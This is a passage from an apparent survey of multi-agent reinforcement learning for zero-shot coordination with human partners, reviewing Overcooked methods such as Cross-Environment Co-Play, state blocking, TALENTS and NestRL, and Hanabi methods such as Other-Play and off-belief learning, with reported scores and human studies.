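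The version steered with human data scored highest in both kitchens, 60% above the best earlier method in Counter Circuit and 43% above it in Multi-strategy Counter. In Multi-strategy Counter, the best earlier method was training with a clone, which had beaten all three simulated populations, although Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in simpler kitchens. Training the generative model on human games alone helped only half the time, probably because there were only 20 to 50 games. The model seems to have learned many ways to cook from the large simulated data set, and the human games then showed which of those ways to use for practice.

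### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

All these agents learn to work with unfamiliar partners in one kitchen and have to train again when the layout changes. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in a newly generated kitchen each game.

Self-play can produce private habits that fail with strangers, but changing the environment in every game makes such habits less useful. The researchers illustrate this with a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach two green squares, one each. If the squares never move, self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with an agent that learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change in every game, a memorised route no longer works, and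 the agent needs a rule that depends on where everything is. Separately trained agents are more likely to arrive at the same rule of this kind. For example, if each agent is already next to a different square, both can see who should take which.

In this game, the agent scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid left out of its training, close to the 0.955 that ideal play with either convention earns. When the researchers added two pink squares and rewarded the agents for taking either both green or both pink squares, the score with unfamiliar partners fell to 0.404, still above Fictitious Co-Play's 0.251.

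For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It ensures that the cooks can reach what they need, and it can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The agent trains for 3 billion timesteps. The researchers tested it in the five original kitchens, which the generator never reproduces. These kitchens are only partly new to the agent, because it has trained with the same walls but with the objects in different places.

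In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen earned no reward, while the agent from Cross-Environment Cooperation could still work with unfamiliar partners. Further training in one particular kitchen improved that agent's performance there but worsened it in the generated kitchens.

Jha and colleagues then tested the cross-environment agent with 80 people, 40 each in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), even though Fictitious Co-Play had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a 2023 method that had also trained there. E3T trains its agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random actions, and uses a second network to predict the partner's next move. Yet people rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptive, more consistent and less frustrating than the alternatives, and collided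 with it least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gives way more readily, which people like but which can lower the score when the person's plan is poor.

### Changing both

Varying the kitchen removes a convention only if the convention stops working when the kitchen changes. "Red goes up" depends on where the squares are, but "keep right" works in every corridor. One agent could train in many corridors and still learn to keep right, while another learned to keep left. Agents could likewise differ on whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise round a kitchen.

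Zhang and colleagues found that such conventions survive. They trained agents separately by self-play on generated kitchens, then placed each one in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion. Some went up, to go round clockwise, and others went right, to go round anticlockwise. In Counter Circuit, a cook holding an onion below a pot moved on to the left in some cases and turned to the pot in others.

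Zhang and colleagues also tested a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only while both stand on the same one of two goals. Agents from self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals were in new places. Agents from Cross-Environment Cooperation coped with new places but did worse with new partners. When both the places and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents from Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. This game may be particularly hard for Cross-Environment Cooperation agents because the two goals are equally good. The rules "take the upper one" and "take the lower one" both work anywhere on the map, so moving the goals gives an agent no reason to abandon either.

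Cross-Environment Co-Play combines the two kinds of variety. If J(π, σ; m) is the average reward that π and σ earn together in kitchen m, the methods compare as follows, with m₀ for a single fixed kitchen:

| Method | What changes in training | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Nothing | J(π, π; m₀) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | The partner | Average of J(π, σ; m₀) over partners σ |
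| Cross-Environment Cooperation | The kitchen | Average of J(π, π; m) over kitchens m |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Both | Average of J(π, σ; m) over partners σ and kitchens m |

The new method has two stages. In the first, each partner σᵢ trains separately by self-play to maximise the average of J(σᵢ, σᵢ; m) over generated kitchens. As in Fictitious Co-Play, the researchers keep early, middle and late versions of each partner. In the second stage, the final agent trains with these frozen versions to maximise the objective in the last row of the table. Six partners, saved three times each, were enough for the experiments.

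Simply combining both kinds of variety can sharply reduce performance. When Jha and colleagues trained with E3T's half-random partners in generated kitchens, the score with unfamiliar partners in the five original kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. Learning was noisier, and they suspected that the combination would need larger networks and more time.

Zhang and colleagues gave their agent an additional task, which is to predict what the game will look like at the next timestep. The agent's network condenses everything it has observed so far into a list of numbers, zₜ. From zₜ and the agent's own action aₜ, another part of the network predicts the next state sₜ₊₁. The loss is the average of

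−log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ),

which is small when the network gave a high probability to what then happened. If it gave the true next state a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and at 0.5 it is about 0.69. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times this loss, where λ sets its weight. Since the agent already knows its own action, it can't predict well without some idea of what its partner is about to do, and zₜ therefore has to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Without the prediction task, agents scored clearly lower in cross-play. But E3T predicts its partner's moves as well, so prediction can't be the whole reason that this combination worked and the earlier one failed. It may matter just as much that the new partners were frozen and mostly knew how to cook.

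To test the method with people, the researchers randomly assigned 73 participants to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After a tutorial, each participant played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents, in random order. One was the new agent, and the other five were trained with Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population-based training, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, which rewards an agent for working out who its partner is. Four of these five had trained in the kitchen they were tested in, while the new agent had not. Across the two kitchens, the new agent still earned a significantly higher average return than each of the others. Participants also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

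The comparison leaves out some strong competitors, including GAMMA, agents trained on human games, and E3T, which had scored higher with people than Cross-Environment Cooperation. The new method also needs more computing. It trains the final agent and its six partners for 3 billion timesteps each, or about 21 billion in total, seven times as many as a single agent from Cross-Environment Cooperation.

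### Partners that avoid part of the kitchen

Kang and colleagues get some of the effect of a new kitchen without building one. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, chooses a situation from earlier games, such as a cook standing in a certain passage, and trains partners that lose points for getting near it. The partners' reward is

r − α / (distance to the blocked situation + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The partners still have to deliver soup, so they find another way of doing it. If the short route is blocked, they go the long way round. The method can also block several situations at once, in which case it adds up the penalties.

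The final agent plays half its training games with copies of itself and half with such partners. It receives the ordinary reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding, so it sees the partner take longer routes for no visible reason. State blocking therefore resembles Hidden-Utility Self-Play with one kind of hidden preference, a dislike of being in a certain place. The method takes these preferences from recorded situations, so nobody has to think them up in advance.

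Some situations are essential, such as picking up a dish, and a partner that avoids them can't cook. The method therefore estimates how much the score drops when a situation is blocked, ΔV, and chooses which situation to block with a probability proportional to exp(−β ΔV). β starts at 0, which makes all situations equally likely to be chosen, and then rises to 1. At that point, a situation with a ΔV of 2 is e⁻², or about 14%, as likely to be chosen as one with a ΔV of 0. In Counter Circuit, choosing situations without this adjustment lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 119, and training without any blocked partners lowered it to 38.

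The method did particularly well in a game with many equivalent conventions. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to occupy four different goals, which they can share out in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 out of 1,000 with their copies and 77 with strangers. Fictitious Co-Play reached 236 with strangers, and state blocking 957. In two of the Overcooked kitchens, separately trained agents earned these average scores together:

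| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 83 | 143 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | 52 | 175 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 |

Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play 35 one-minute games each, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork.

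These margins are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers tuned the size of the penalty and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen. They also list only five environments for Cross-Environment Cooperation, so the version they tested may have had much less variety than the original. Rankings in this field depend a good deal on who runs the comparison. In Counter Circuit, Cross-Environment Cooperation scored about half as much as Fictitious Co-Play, whereas Jha and colleagues had found it ahead on average over the five kitchens. E3T, which did best with people in the 2025 study, scored only 38 in cross-play in Counter Circuit.

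### Whether simulated variety covers human variety

All these methods, except where GAMMA uses human recordings, assume that if the simulated partners are varied enough, people will resemble some of them closely enough for the agent to cope. The objection is that simulated partners can differ from each other in many ways without any of them playing like a person.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements partly support this objection. In both kitchens of their human study, CoMeDi's training partners were the most varied and their own were the least. In Coordination Ring, for example, variety measured 0.456 for CoMeDi's partners and 0.245 for Zhang and colleagues' partners. Yet people scored higher with the agent trained with the least varied partners. That agent had also practised in many kitchens and learned to predict what comes next, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the partners.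 But it shows that a population's variety is a poor guide to how well an agent trained with it will do with people.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* offers more direct evidence. It uses the encoder to place recorded games on a map, where games played in a similar style lie close together. The simulated populations filled only part of the map and may have missed part of the human range. The map is suggestive at best, because it reduces many dimensions to two and depends on which differences the encoder has learned to represent. The missing tomato cooks are better evidence, because a method designed to find different conventions produced no partners who made tomato soup, one of the two soups on the menu.

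A pool can also contain the right partners in the wrong proportions. Suppose that waiting at a corner gains an agent 60 points with anticlockwise partners and loses it 10 points with clockwise ones, and that the agent can't tell in time which kind it has met. If 5% of the pool goes anticlockwise, waiting changes its average score by 0.05 × 60 − 0.95 × 10 = −6.5 points, so training removes the habit. But if half of all people go anticlockwise, waiting would gain the agent an average of 25 points with human partners. One purpose of steering GAMMA with human games is to correct these proportions.

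On the other hand, agents trained only with simulated partners have done well with people in several independent studies, and Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent trained with a human clone. An agent that has learned to watch its partner and stay out of the way may cope with styles that no simulation contained. The low collision counts for Cross-Environment Cooperation and state blocking fit this explanation, as does Cross-Environment Cooperation's success with people after practising only with itself.

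The kitchens in these studies are small, however, and offer few sensible ways to make soup. In the one kitchen with a second recipe, the clone-trained agent beat the agents trained with the three simulated populations. Neither of the 2026 studies included a clone-trained agent, so it is unclear whether agents trained with the newest simulated partners would match one.

Simulated partners may also fail to react as people do. Most of the partners in these pools learned to cook with copies of themselves, so a cook that circles the kitchen clockwise never trained with one going counterclockwise. When the final agent blocks such a partner's path, the partner has had little practice in responding and, unlike a person, may just keep pushing. A pool can therefore contain every route that people take through a kitchen and still misrepresent how people react when the agent gets in their way.

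## Overcooked: partners who change their strategy during play

A person who notices that an agent always brings the onions may stop fetching them and collect dishes instead. If the agent is also adjusting, the person it had begun to understand now behaves differently. This is mutual adaptation, in which the agent and the person each change their behaviour in response to the other.

Most simulated partners can't change their strategy during play. For example, in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) train their agent with ready-made partners whose next action depends only on the current state of the kitchen. Such a partner may walk around an agent that is in its way, but it can't learn during the game that the agent always brings the onions.

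### Two cooks who keep switching

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies how two cooks adapt to each other in a kitchen with three salad recipes: lettuce and onion, potato and broccoli, and tomato and carrot. A divider separates the cooks, and every recipe needs one ingredient from each side. They have 40 timesteps to chop the ingredients, put them on a shared plate and deliver one salad. They can't talk, so each has to work out from the other's actions which salad to make. The same two cooks play five rounds in a row.

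In a simplified version, each cook picks a recipe at the start of a round and sticks to it until the next. After a failure, both the agent and the person switch to the recipe the other one has just tried:

| Round | Agent | Person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tomato | Lettuce | No salad |
| 2 | Lettuce | Tomato | No salad |
| 3 | Tomato | Lettuce | No salad |

The agent and the person will never coordinate, although each is following a sensible rule. If the person had stayed with lettuce, the agent's switch would have worked in round 2. An agent that has trained only with partners who never change recipe is likely to learn this rule, because it works with all of them from the second round on.

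The cycle ends if the person and the agent both know a rule for who switches recipes after a failure. If the rule is that the person keeps her recipe and the agent switches, both make lettuce salad in round 2 and can go on making it. The opposite rule would work just as well, because exactly one of them would still switch. If neither switches, the agent keeps making tomato salad while the person makes lettuce salad.

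Strangers have no agreed rule, but the agent can keep its recipe once and, if that fails, switch to the person's. This works in round 2 with a person who always switches and in round 3 with one who never does. It fails if the person does the same, since both will keep their recipes in round 2 and switch in round 3. As Biswas and colleagues note, Loftin and Oliehoek showed in 2022 that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games.

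Trained agents also have this problem. Agents from five earlier methods had practised only with cooks whose strategy stayed fixed. They succeeded in about 95% of rounds with such cooks, but in only 35% to 56% with partners who adapted. An earlier paper from the same group, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), reports that such agents kept switching back and forth between recipes when their partners adapted.

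Training two adapting agents together, an obvious remedy, brings back the private codes of self-play, because each agent can come to rely on any habit of the other's, however arbitrary. One pair might learn that a pause before picking up a carrot means "you deliver", a signal no other partner would understand. Biswas and colleagues found that agents trained this way succeeded in every round with their training partners but in only 18.75% of rounds with unfamiliar partners. Agents from different training runs often failed together even when they had settled on the same recipe, so their codes must have covered more than the choice of recipe.

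### Recognising the partner's strategy

An agent can work out what its partner is doing now and switch to a response that suits it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called TALENTS. Like GAMMA, TALENTS trains a variational autoencoder on games between simulated cooks. The autoencoder learns to sum up each cook's style in a few numbers and to imitate that style. Cooks with similar habits end up close together in the "latent strategy space" that these numbers define.

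A clustering algorithm then divides the space into K groups, each representing one type of strategy. In every training game, the autoencoder plays a cook from one of the groups, and the agent is told which one. For each type, the agent learns an adjustment that makes some of its own actions more likely and others less likely.

With a stranger, the agent has to find out the type for itself. It gives each type c a weight w, equal at first, and has each type predict the stranger's next action. After seeing what the stranger did, it updates the weights in two steps:

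1. Multiply each weight by exp(−ηℓ), where the loss ℓ is −log of the probability that the type gave to the actual action. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Replace each weight w with (1 − α)w + α/K, so that every type keeps a small share.

The agent then plays its response to the type with the largest weight. The number η sets how strongly each observation affects the weights, and α sets how much weight is shared among the types.

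The sharing step matters when a person changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, η is 1, and a person behaves like type A for 50 moves. Type A gives each of these moves a probability of 0.8, and type B gives it 0.2. Then the person changes strategy and the probabilities reverse. Without sharing, type B's weight takes 50 moves to catch up with type A's, because each new observation cancels only one old one. With α at 0.1, B's weight never falls below 0.05, and it exceeds A's after two moves.

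This algorithm, called fixed share, has a mathematical limit on its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best sequence of types chosen with hindsight. Over T moves, if that sequence consists of m stretches with one type each, the regret grows no faster than about √(T(m ln K + m ln(T/m))). The average regret per move therefore shrinks in a long game with few changes of strategy. Li and colleagues conclude that, with an entirely new kind of partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the most similar type it knows. This conclusion goes further than the mathematical result, which limits the agent's errors in predicting moves but does not directly limit how much soup the team fails to deliver.

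The researchers tested TALENTS in kitchens with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. They compared it with GAMMA and with an agent trained directly as a best response to the same partner population. When all three had learned from partners with varied preferences, TALENTS scored 842 in an open kitchen with unfamiliar simulated partners, GAMMA scored 574 and the best-response agent scored 470. But in Forced Coordination, the best-response agent scored 79 and TALENTS 57. Many of the generated partners are unhelpful, and an agent that can't score alone learns little from them.

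In another test, the researchers switched to a different partner halfway through the game. The version without sharing did not detect the change and earned less in the second half.

Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each played a four-minute game with each of the three agents, in one of three kitchens. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two (p < 0.05), and participants found it more fluent and trustworthy than the best-response agent. Judging by the reported statistics, only about 86 people remained in the score comparison after the researchers removed inactive players.

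Fixed share tracks changes in the partner's strategy but does not model their causes. In the test with a replaced partner, the agent's behaviour did not cause the change. If the person changes recipe because the agent did, the agent may recognise her latest recipe and switch to it just as she moves to another.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction more simply. A language model writes the agent's policy as a tree of if-then rules that people can read. One part of the tree predicts what the partner will do next, and the other chooses an action that fits. For instance, if a soup is ready and the partner seems likely to deliver it, the agent starts on the onions for the next one. After each practice game, the language model uses a record of the game to fix the rules that failed.

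Removing the prediction lowered the score with simulated partners in all ten combinations of kitchen and starting position, by between 0.7 and 14.4 points. But in six of the ten, the best version was one in which the language model thought about the partner while writing the rules, but the rules themselves didn't use the prediction. With people, the full version had the highest average in all five kitchens. The researchers suggest that acting on a prediction is less reliable when a partner's behaviour is hard to interpret, and some simulated cooks may be harder to interpret than people.

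### Practising with partners who adapt

Biswas and colleagues instead have the agent practice with partners who respond to it. They describe the problem as an interactive POMDP. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent can't see everything that matters and has to estimate the hidden part from what it observes. In the interactive version, the hidden part includes the partner's beliefs and how the partner acts on them.

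The partner's beliefs may be about the agent, whose own beliefs are about the partner, and so on without end. The researchers limit this to two levels. A level-0 cook follows its recipe whatever its partner does. A level-1 cook tries to work out which recipe a level-0 partner is following. A level-2 cook expects its partner to be trying to predict its actions.

Calculating these beliefs exactly would take far too long, so the researchers approximate them by training in stages, a method they call NestRL. They write three level-0 cooks by hand, one for each recipe, and train level-1 cooks with them. Then they freeze the level-1 cooks and train the level-2 agent with those.

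Freezing a level-1 cook's network stops it from learning new habits, but the cook can still adapt during play because it has a memory. What it does in round 2 can depend on what the agent did in round 1. The level-2 agent therefore plays with partners who respond to it but can't develop a private code with it.

Biswas and colleagues prove that private codes cannot arise in this way if the level-0 cooks have none and, at every level, a single policy can play perfectly with all the partners from the level below. The second condition is demanding, and real training meets it only roughly. The trained agent's success rate was 13.5 percentage points lower with unfamiliar adaptive partners than with those from its training, so it had learned some habits that suited particular partners. The drop was 81 points for the agents that learned together.

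Training the cooks in stages gave them different roles, without any programmed rule for who yields. Level-1 cooks learned to wait, and in 85.5% of rounds they committed to a recipe only after their level-0 partner had. Two cooks who both wait get nothing done, so the level-2 agent learned to go first, and did so in 79.6% of rounds with unfamiliar level-1 partners. When it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's recipe 84% of the time.

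The agent succeeded in 82% of rounds with adaptive partners it had never met. An agent with the same network, trained only with the fixed cooks, succeeded in 63%. The researchers also retrained the agents from the five earlier methods with adaptive partners, and all improved, by 20 to 57 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the choice of training partners, with little depending on one network design.

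In a harder kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two, and the agent didn't know which two. It learned to probe by picking up one ingredient and holding it while it watched the partner. A partner who could use that ingredient typically reacted after 12 timesteps, compared with 29 for one who could not. In 61% of cases where the ingredient was wrong, the agent switched to one that suited the partner, though only 21% of those rounds then succeeded.

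Most of its success came from choosing correctly at the start, which it did in 87% of rounds. An agent that guessed among the three partner types in the first round and remembered the answer for the other four would also be right 87% of the time ((1/3 + 4)/5).

Probing helped the trained agent beat GPT-6.1, a much more general large language model, when partners could make only two recipes. GPT-6.1 read a description of the kitchen, predicted its partner's intention and chose from skills such as chopping. With these partners it succeeded in 33% of rounds, against 77% for the trained agent, though it improved from 16% in the first round with the same partner to 46% in the fifth. When every partner could make every recipe, GPT-6.1 succeeded more often than the trained agent, in 89% of rounds against 82%. GPT-6.1 had no practice, whereas the trained agent had practised with 30 partners produced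 in the same way as those in the test.

Biswas and colleagues tested their agent with 25 people, who each played two series of five rounds with it and two with PACE, the earlier method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Teams with the new agent delivered a salad in 79.6% of rounds, compared with 52.0% for PACE (p = 0.024). They also improved during a series, while teams with PACE did not. Participants felt less rushed with the new agent and rated it more adaptive (4.42 out of 7, compared with 2.56 for PACE).

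This PACE agent had trained only with partners whose strategies stayed fixed. Training it with adaptive partners had raised its success rate with simulated partners from 56% to 83%, but people never played with that version. The study therefore supports training with adaptive partners but provides little evidence about which network to use.

### Steering the team towards a plan that works

An agent can also try to change what the team is doing. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that an agent trained to work with every kind of partner may become a generalist that never helps a team find a good plan. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering, starts with a pool of simulated teams. The members of each team train together and receive the usual reward for soup, a bonus for acting differently from the other teams, and a bonus for influence.

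The influence bonus rewards actions that make a teammate more likely to do something important soon afterwards. The important action is defined as the one expected to change the kitchen most, taking into account where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. Two networks estimate how likely the teammate is to take that action within the next few timesteps. The first receives only the current situation as input, while the second also receives the agent's latest action. The bonus is how much the second estimate exceeds the first, if at all, averaged over all teammates. For example, if passing an onion across the counter raises the chance that a teammate will put it in the pot from 0.3 to 0.7, the bonus is 0.4.

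Another network then learns to recognise the teams from their play. Given the recent history h of a game, it estimates the probability p(m) that the players resemble team m. Since the researchers know how well each team scored, they can rate the current state of play as

Q(h) = Σ p(m) S(m),

where S(m) is the team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The final agent earns a steering bonus whenever Q rises over a short period. Suppose one team in the pool has a score of 0.9 and another 0.4. If play resembles them with probabilities of 20% and 80%, Q is 0.5. If the agent's actions help to shift these to 60% and 40%, Q rises to 0.7 and the bonus is 0.2.

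The method doesn't penalise falls in Q, which the researchers say keeps training stable. In principle, an agent could let play get worse and then improve it again to collect the bonus twice, although it would deliver less soup in the meantime.

Sheng and Paleja tested the agent in teams of two and three. A third player makes adaptation harder because the agent has to fit in with two people who are also adjusting to each other. Ten of the 30 participants each played alone with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as their third teammate. Each team played in three kitchens with the steering agent, GAMMA and an agent from Maximum Entropy Population-based training. The players couldn't talk, and the game waited at every timestep until everyone had chosen an action.

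The researchers report that the steering agent scored significantly higher in four of the 12 comparisons. In two-player Pipeline, a kitchen where ingredients go through many steps before reaching a pot, it scored 251, against 217 for the entropy-trained agent and 174 for GAMMA. In three-player Forced Coordination, it scored 479, against 435 and 423. With only ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed smaller differences in the other comparisons. The gains came in kitchens where a team has to complete several steps before it earns anything, where a hint about good teamwork should help most. But in simulations of three-player Pipeline, the learned agents did worse than a simple human-designed strategy.

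### Adapting to people or steering them

The three studies don't test their agents against one another, so we can't tell from their scores whether adapting or steering works better. Both approaches beat agents trained only with varied partners in at least some kitchens, and each has an advantage over the other.

An agent that adapts can use what the person already knows or wants. But if it always follows, it will also follow her into a bad plan, and if both cooks wait for the other to act, they won't make any food. Steering the person avoids this delay and can lead the team to a plan that neither partner would have found otherwise, but the agent may make a decision that the person wanted to make herself.

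The team's score doesn't reflect this loss when all the recipes are worth the same. In an invented example, every salad earns the team 10 points, and the person gets an extra b points of private satisfaction from her favourite of the three recipes. An agent that picks a recipe at random and leads delivers a salad in 90% of rounds, which earns the team an average of 9 points per round. An agent that waits for her choice sometimes starts too late, so it delivers in 75% of rounds and earns the team 7.5. Counting her private satisfaction, the person gets an average of 0.9 × (10 + b/3) points per round when the agent leads and 0.75 × (10 + b) when it waits. Once b exceeds about 3.3 points, she is better off with the agent that waits, even though the team scores less.

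None of the three studies measured anything like b. Biswas and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each series in which all five salads arrived, so people had little reason to insist on a favourite. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that their pool of teams may lack the kinds of cooperation people would prefer, in which case the agent can't steer towards them. They also found that participants trusted the agent less than their human teammates, despite its good scores.

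Ratings of adaptiveness also don't show who led. People rated the agent trained by Biswas and colleagues as adaptive, but it usually led when playing with simulated partners. The researchers measured who committed first only in simulated games, so people may have rated the agent highly either because it followed them or because its lead was easy to follow.

The probing agent suggests a compromise, which is to propose a recipe by holding up an ingredient, without committing the team to it. In 97.5% of the rounds in which the agent put something on the plate, it first waited until its partner had picked up or chopped a usable ingredient. A person could use that delay to refuse. But the agent learned to look for what its partner can make, and it may not notice that a person dislikes a recipe, because someone who goes along with it anyway behaves much like someone who doesn't mind.

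## Hanabi: agreeing on what a hint means

In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from a partner, whereas cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen and only have to guess what their partner will do next. The rules make hints so scarce that good players infer more from each one than its literal content. Strangers can fail because they interpret the same hint differently.

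### Why hints need conventions

Hanabi is a common-payoff game for two to five players, and most research uses the two-player version. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Both players hold five cards facing away from themselves, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. Together they build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they add, up to 25.

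On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit on any pile. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that match it. Each hint uses one of eight hint tokens, and the team gets a token back when someone discards a card or completes a colour. Players may not communicate in any other way. The game ends if the team loses all three lives. In many studies the score is then zero, but some researchers let the team keep its points, which raises the averages.

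Players can't give enough literal hints to describe every card. A two-player game allows at most 42 plays and discards, and a perfect score takes 25 plays, which leaves 17 discards. The team can give at most 30 hints, with 8 from the tokens it starts with, 17 from discards and 5 from completed colours. Giving the colour and number of 25 cards one fact at a time would take 50 hints. One hint can describe several cards at once, but players also use conventions to make up for the shortage.

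*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player whose partner tells her that one of her cards is green. She now knows the card's colour, which the researchers call grounded information. If the two have agreed to name a card's colour only when it is safe to play, she also knows that she can play it, but this second conclusion depends entirely on the agreement.

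Agents that train with copies of themselves also develop agreements, but these are arbitrary. For example, they might use a blue hint to mean "play your leftmost card" (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). Such codes work extremely well between players who share them. Dizdarević and colleagues report an average score of 24.61 out of 25 for SPARTA, a search method in which both players know the agreed way of playing.

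A partner who hasn't trained with an agent can't read the codes in its hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents separately with a self-play algorithm called SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. In one pair, an agent named one colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

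### Other-Play: removing codes that depend on labels

The 2020 study introduced a method called Other-Play, which the researchers explain with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they choose the same lever, they both get its payoff. Otherwise, they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9.

Self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, because the other lever pays only 0.9. But nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so a stranger who also picks one of them will match the agent's choice only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one that both players can single out, so if both reason this way, they get 0.9 every time.

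Other-Play finds such choices by training an agent with relabelled copies of itself. A relabelling φ swaps things that make no difference to the game, such as the labels of the nine equivalent levers. Self-play maximises J(π, π), the average reward when a policy plays with its own copy, whereas Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings. Under Other-Play, if an agent always pulls the third lever, its partner may pull any of the nine, so the agent learns to pull the one lever that differs from the rest.

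The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways. During training, each player sees the colours shuffled in its own way. If one agent hints blue to mean "play your leftmost card", its partner sees the hint as blue only one time in five, so the code is no longer useful.

Agents trained with Other-Play can still use codes based on numbers, because numbers are not interchangeable when a 1 has to be played before a 2. They can also use any code that treats all colours alike. For example, one such agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

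Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Another change was to train the agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, which encourages them to act on what they know about their cards. This extra task alone raised the score to 17.65, and combining it with Other-Play raised it to 22.07.

To test the method with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent, although in this study they kept their points when that happened. In comparisons between games with the same shuffled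 deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15, tied in 2 and did worse in 3 (p = 0.004).

The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but people did badly with it. Like corridor agents that always learn to keep left, these agents may have shared habits that people lacked.

### Off-belief learning: taking hints at face value

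Other-Play needs a list of what is interchangeable in the game, and it doesn't remove private codes that the list doesn't affect. Off-belief learning prevents private codes without such a list, by treating a partner's past and future moves differently.

When an agent works out what its own cards might be, it assumes that its partner's earlier moves came from a fixed policy π₀, which acts at random. When it plans ahead, it assumes that both players will follow π₁, the policy it is learning. The value of an action a is then

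Q(a) = Σ P(h | what the player has seen, π₀) × V(h, a, π₁),

summed over the hands h that the player might hold. V is the number of further points the team can expect if the player takes action a with hand h and both players follow π₁ from then on. Training makes π₁ favour the actions with the highest Q.

A random partner is just as likely to point out a playable green card as an unplayable one, so the player learns from the hint only that her card is green. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so at the start of the game, ignoring the cards she can see, hers has a 30% chance of being playable. No code can form, because nobody reads more into a hint than its literal content. The partner still has a reason to give useful hints, because the player will make good use of the facts.

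Hu and colleagues show why the split between past and future matters in a small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can send a free signal with a light bulb, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which costs 5, or end the game for 1 point. Three training methods led to three different outcomes:

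- Self-play agents used the light as a code. This earned 10 points with a partner that used the same code and lost 10 with one that used the opposite code.
- Agents trained as a best response to a random partner ended the game for 1 point, because a random Bob may guess wrong even if he can see the pet.
- Off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points every time, including with agents from other training runs.

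The researchers then train a second level, which uses the level-1 policy as its π₀. Suppose, for illustration, that a level-1 partner points out playable green cards half the time and unplayable ones a tenth of the time. By Bayes' rule, the hint raises the chance that the card is playable from 30% to 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 68%. A level-2 player can act on this, a level-3 player can build on level 2, and so on. This process brings conventions back, but in principle every training run arrives at the same ones because all runs start from the same random policy.

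These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column uses a clone that Hu and colleagues trained on games from an online board game site:

| Method | With a copy | With other training runs | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
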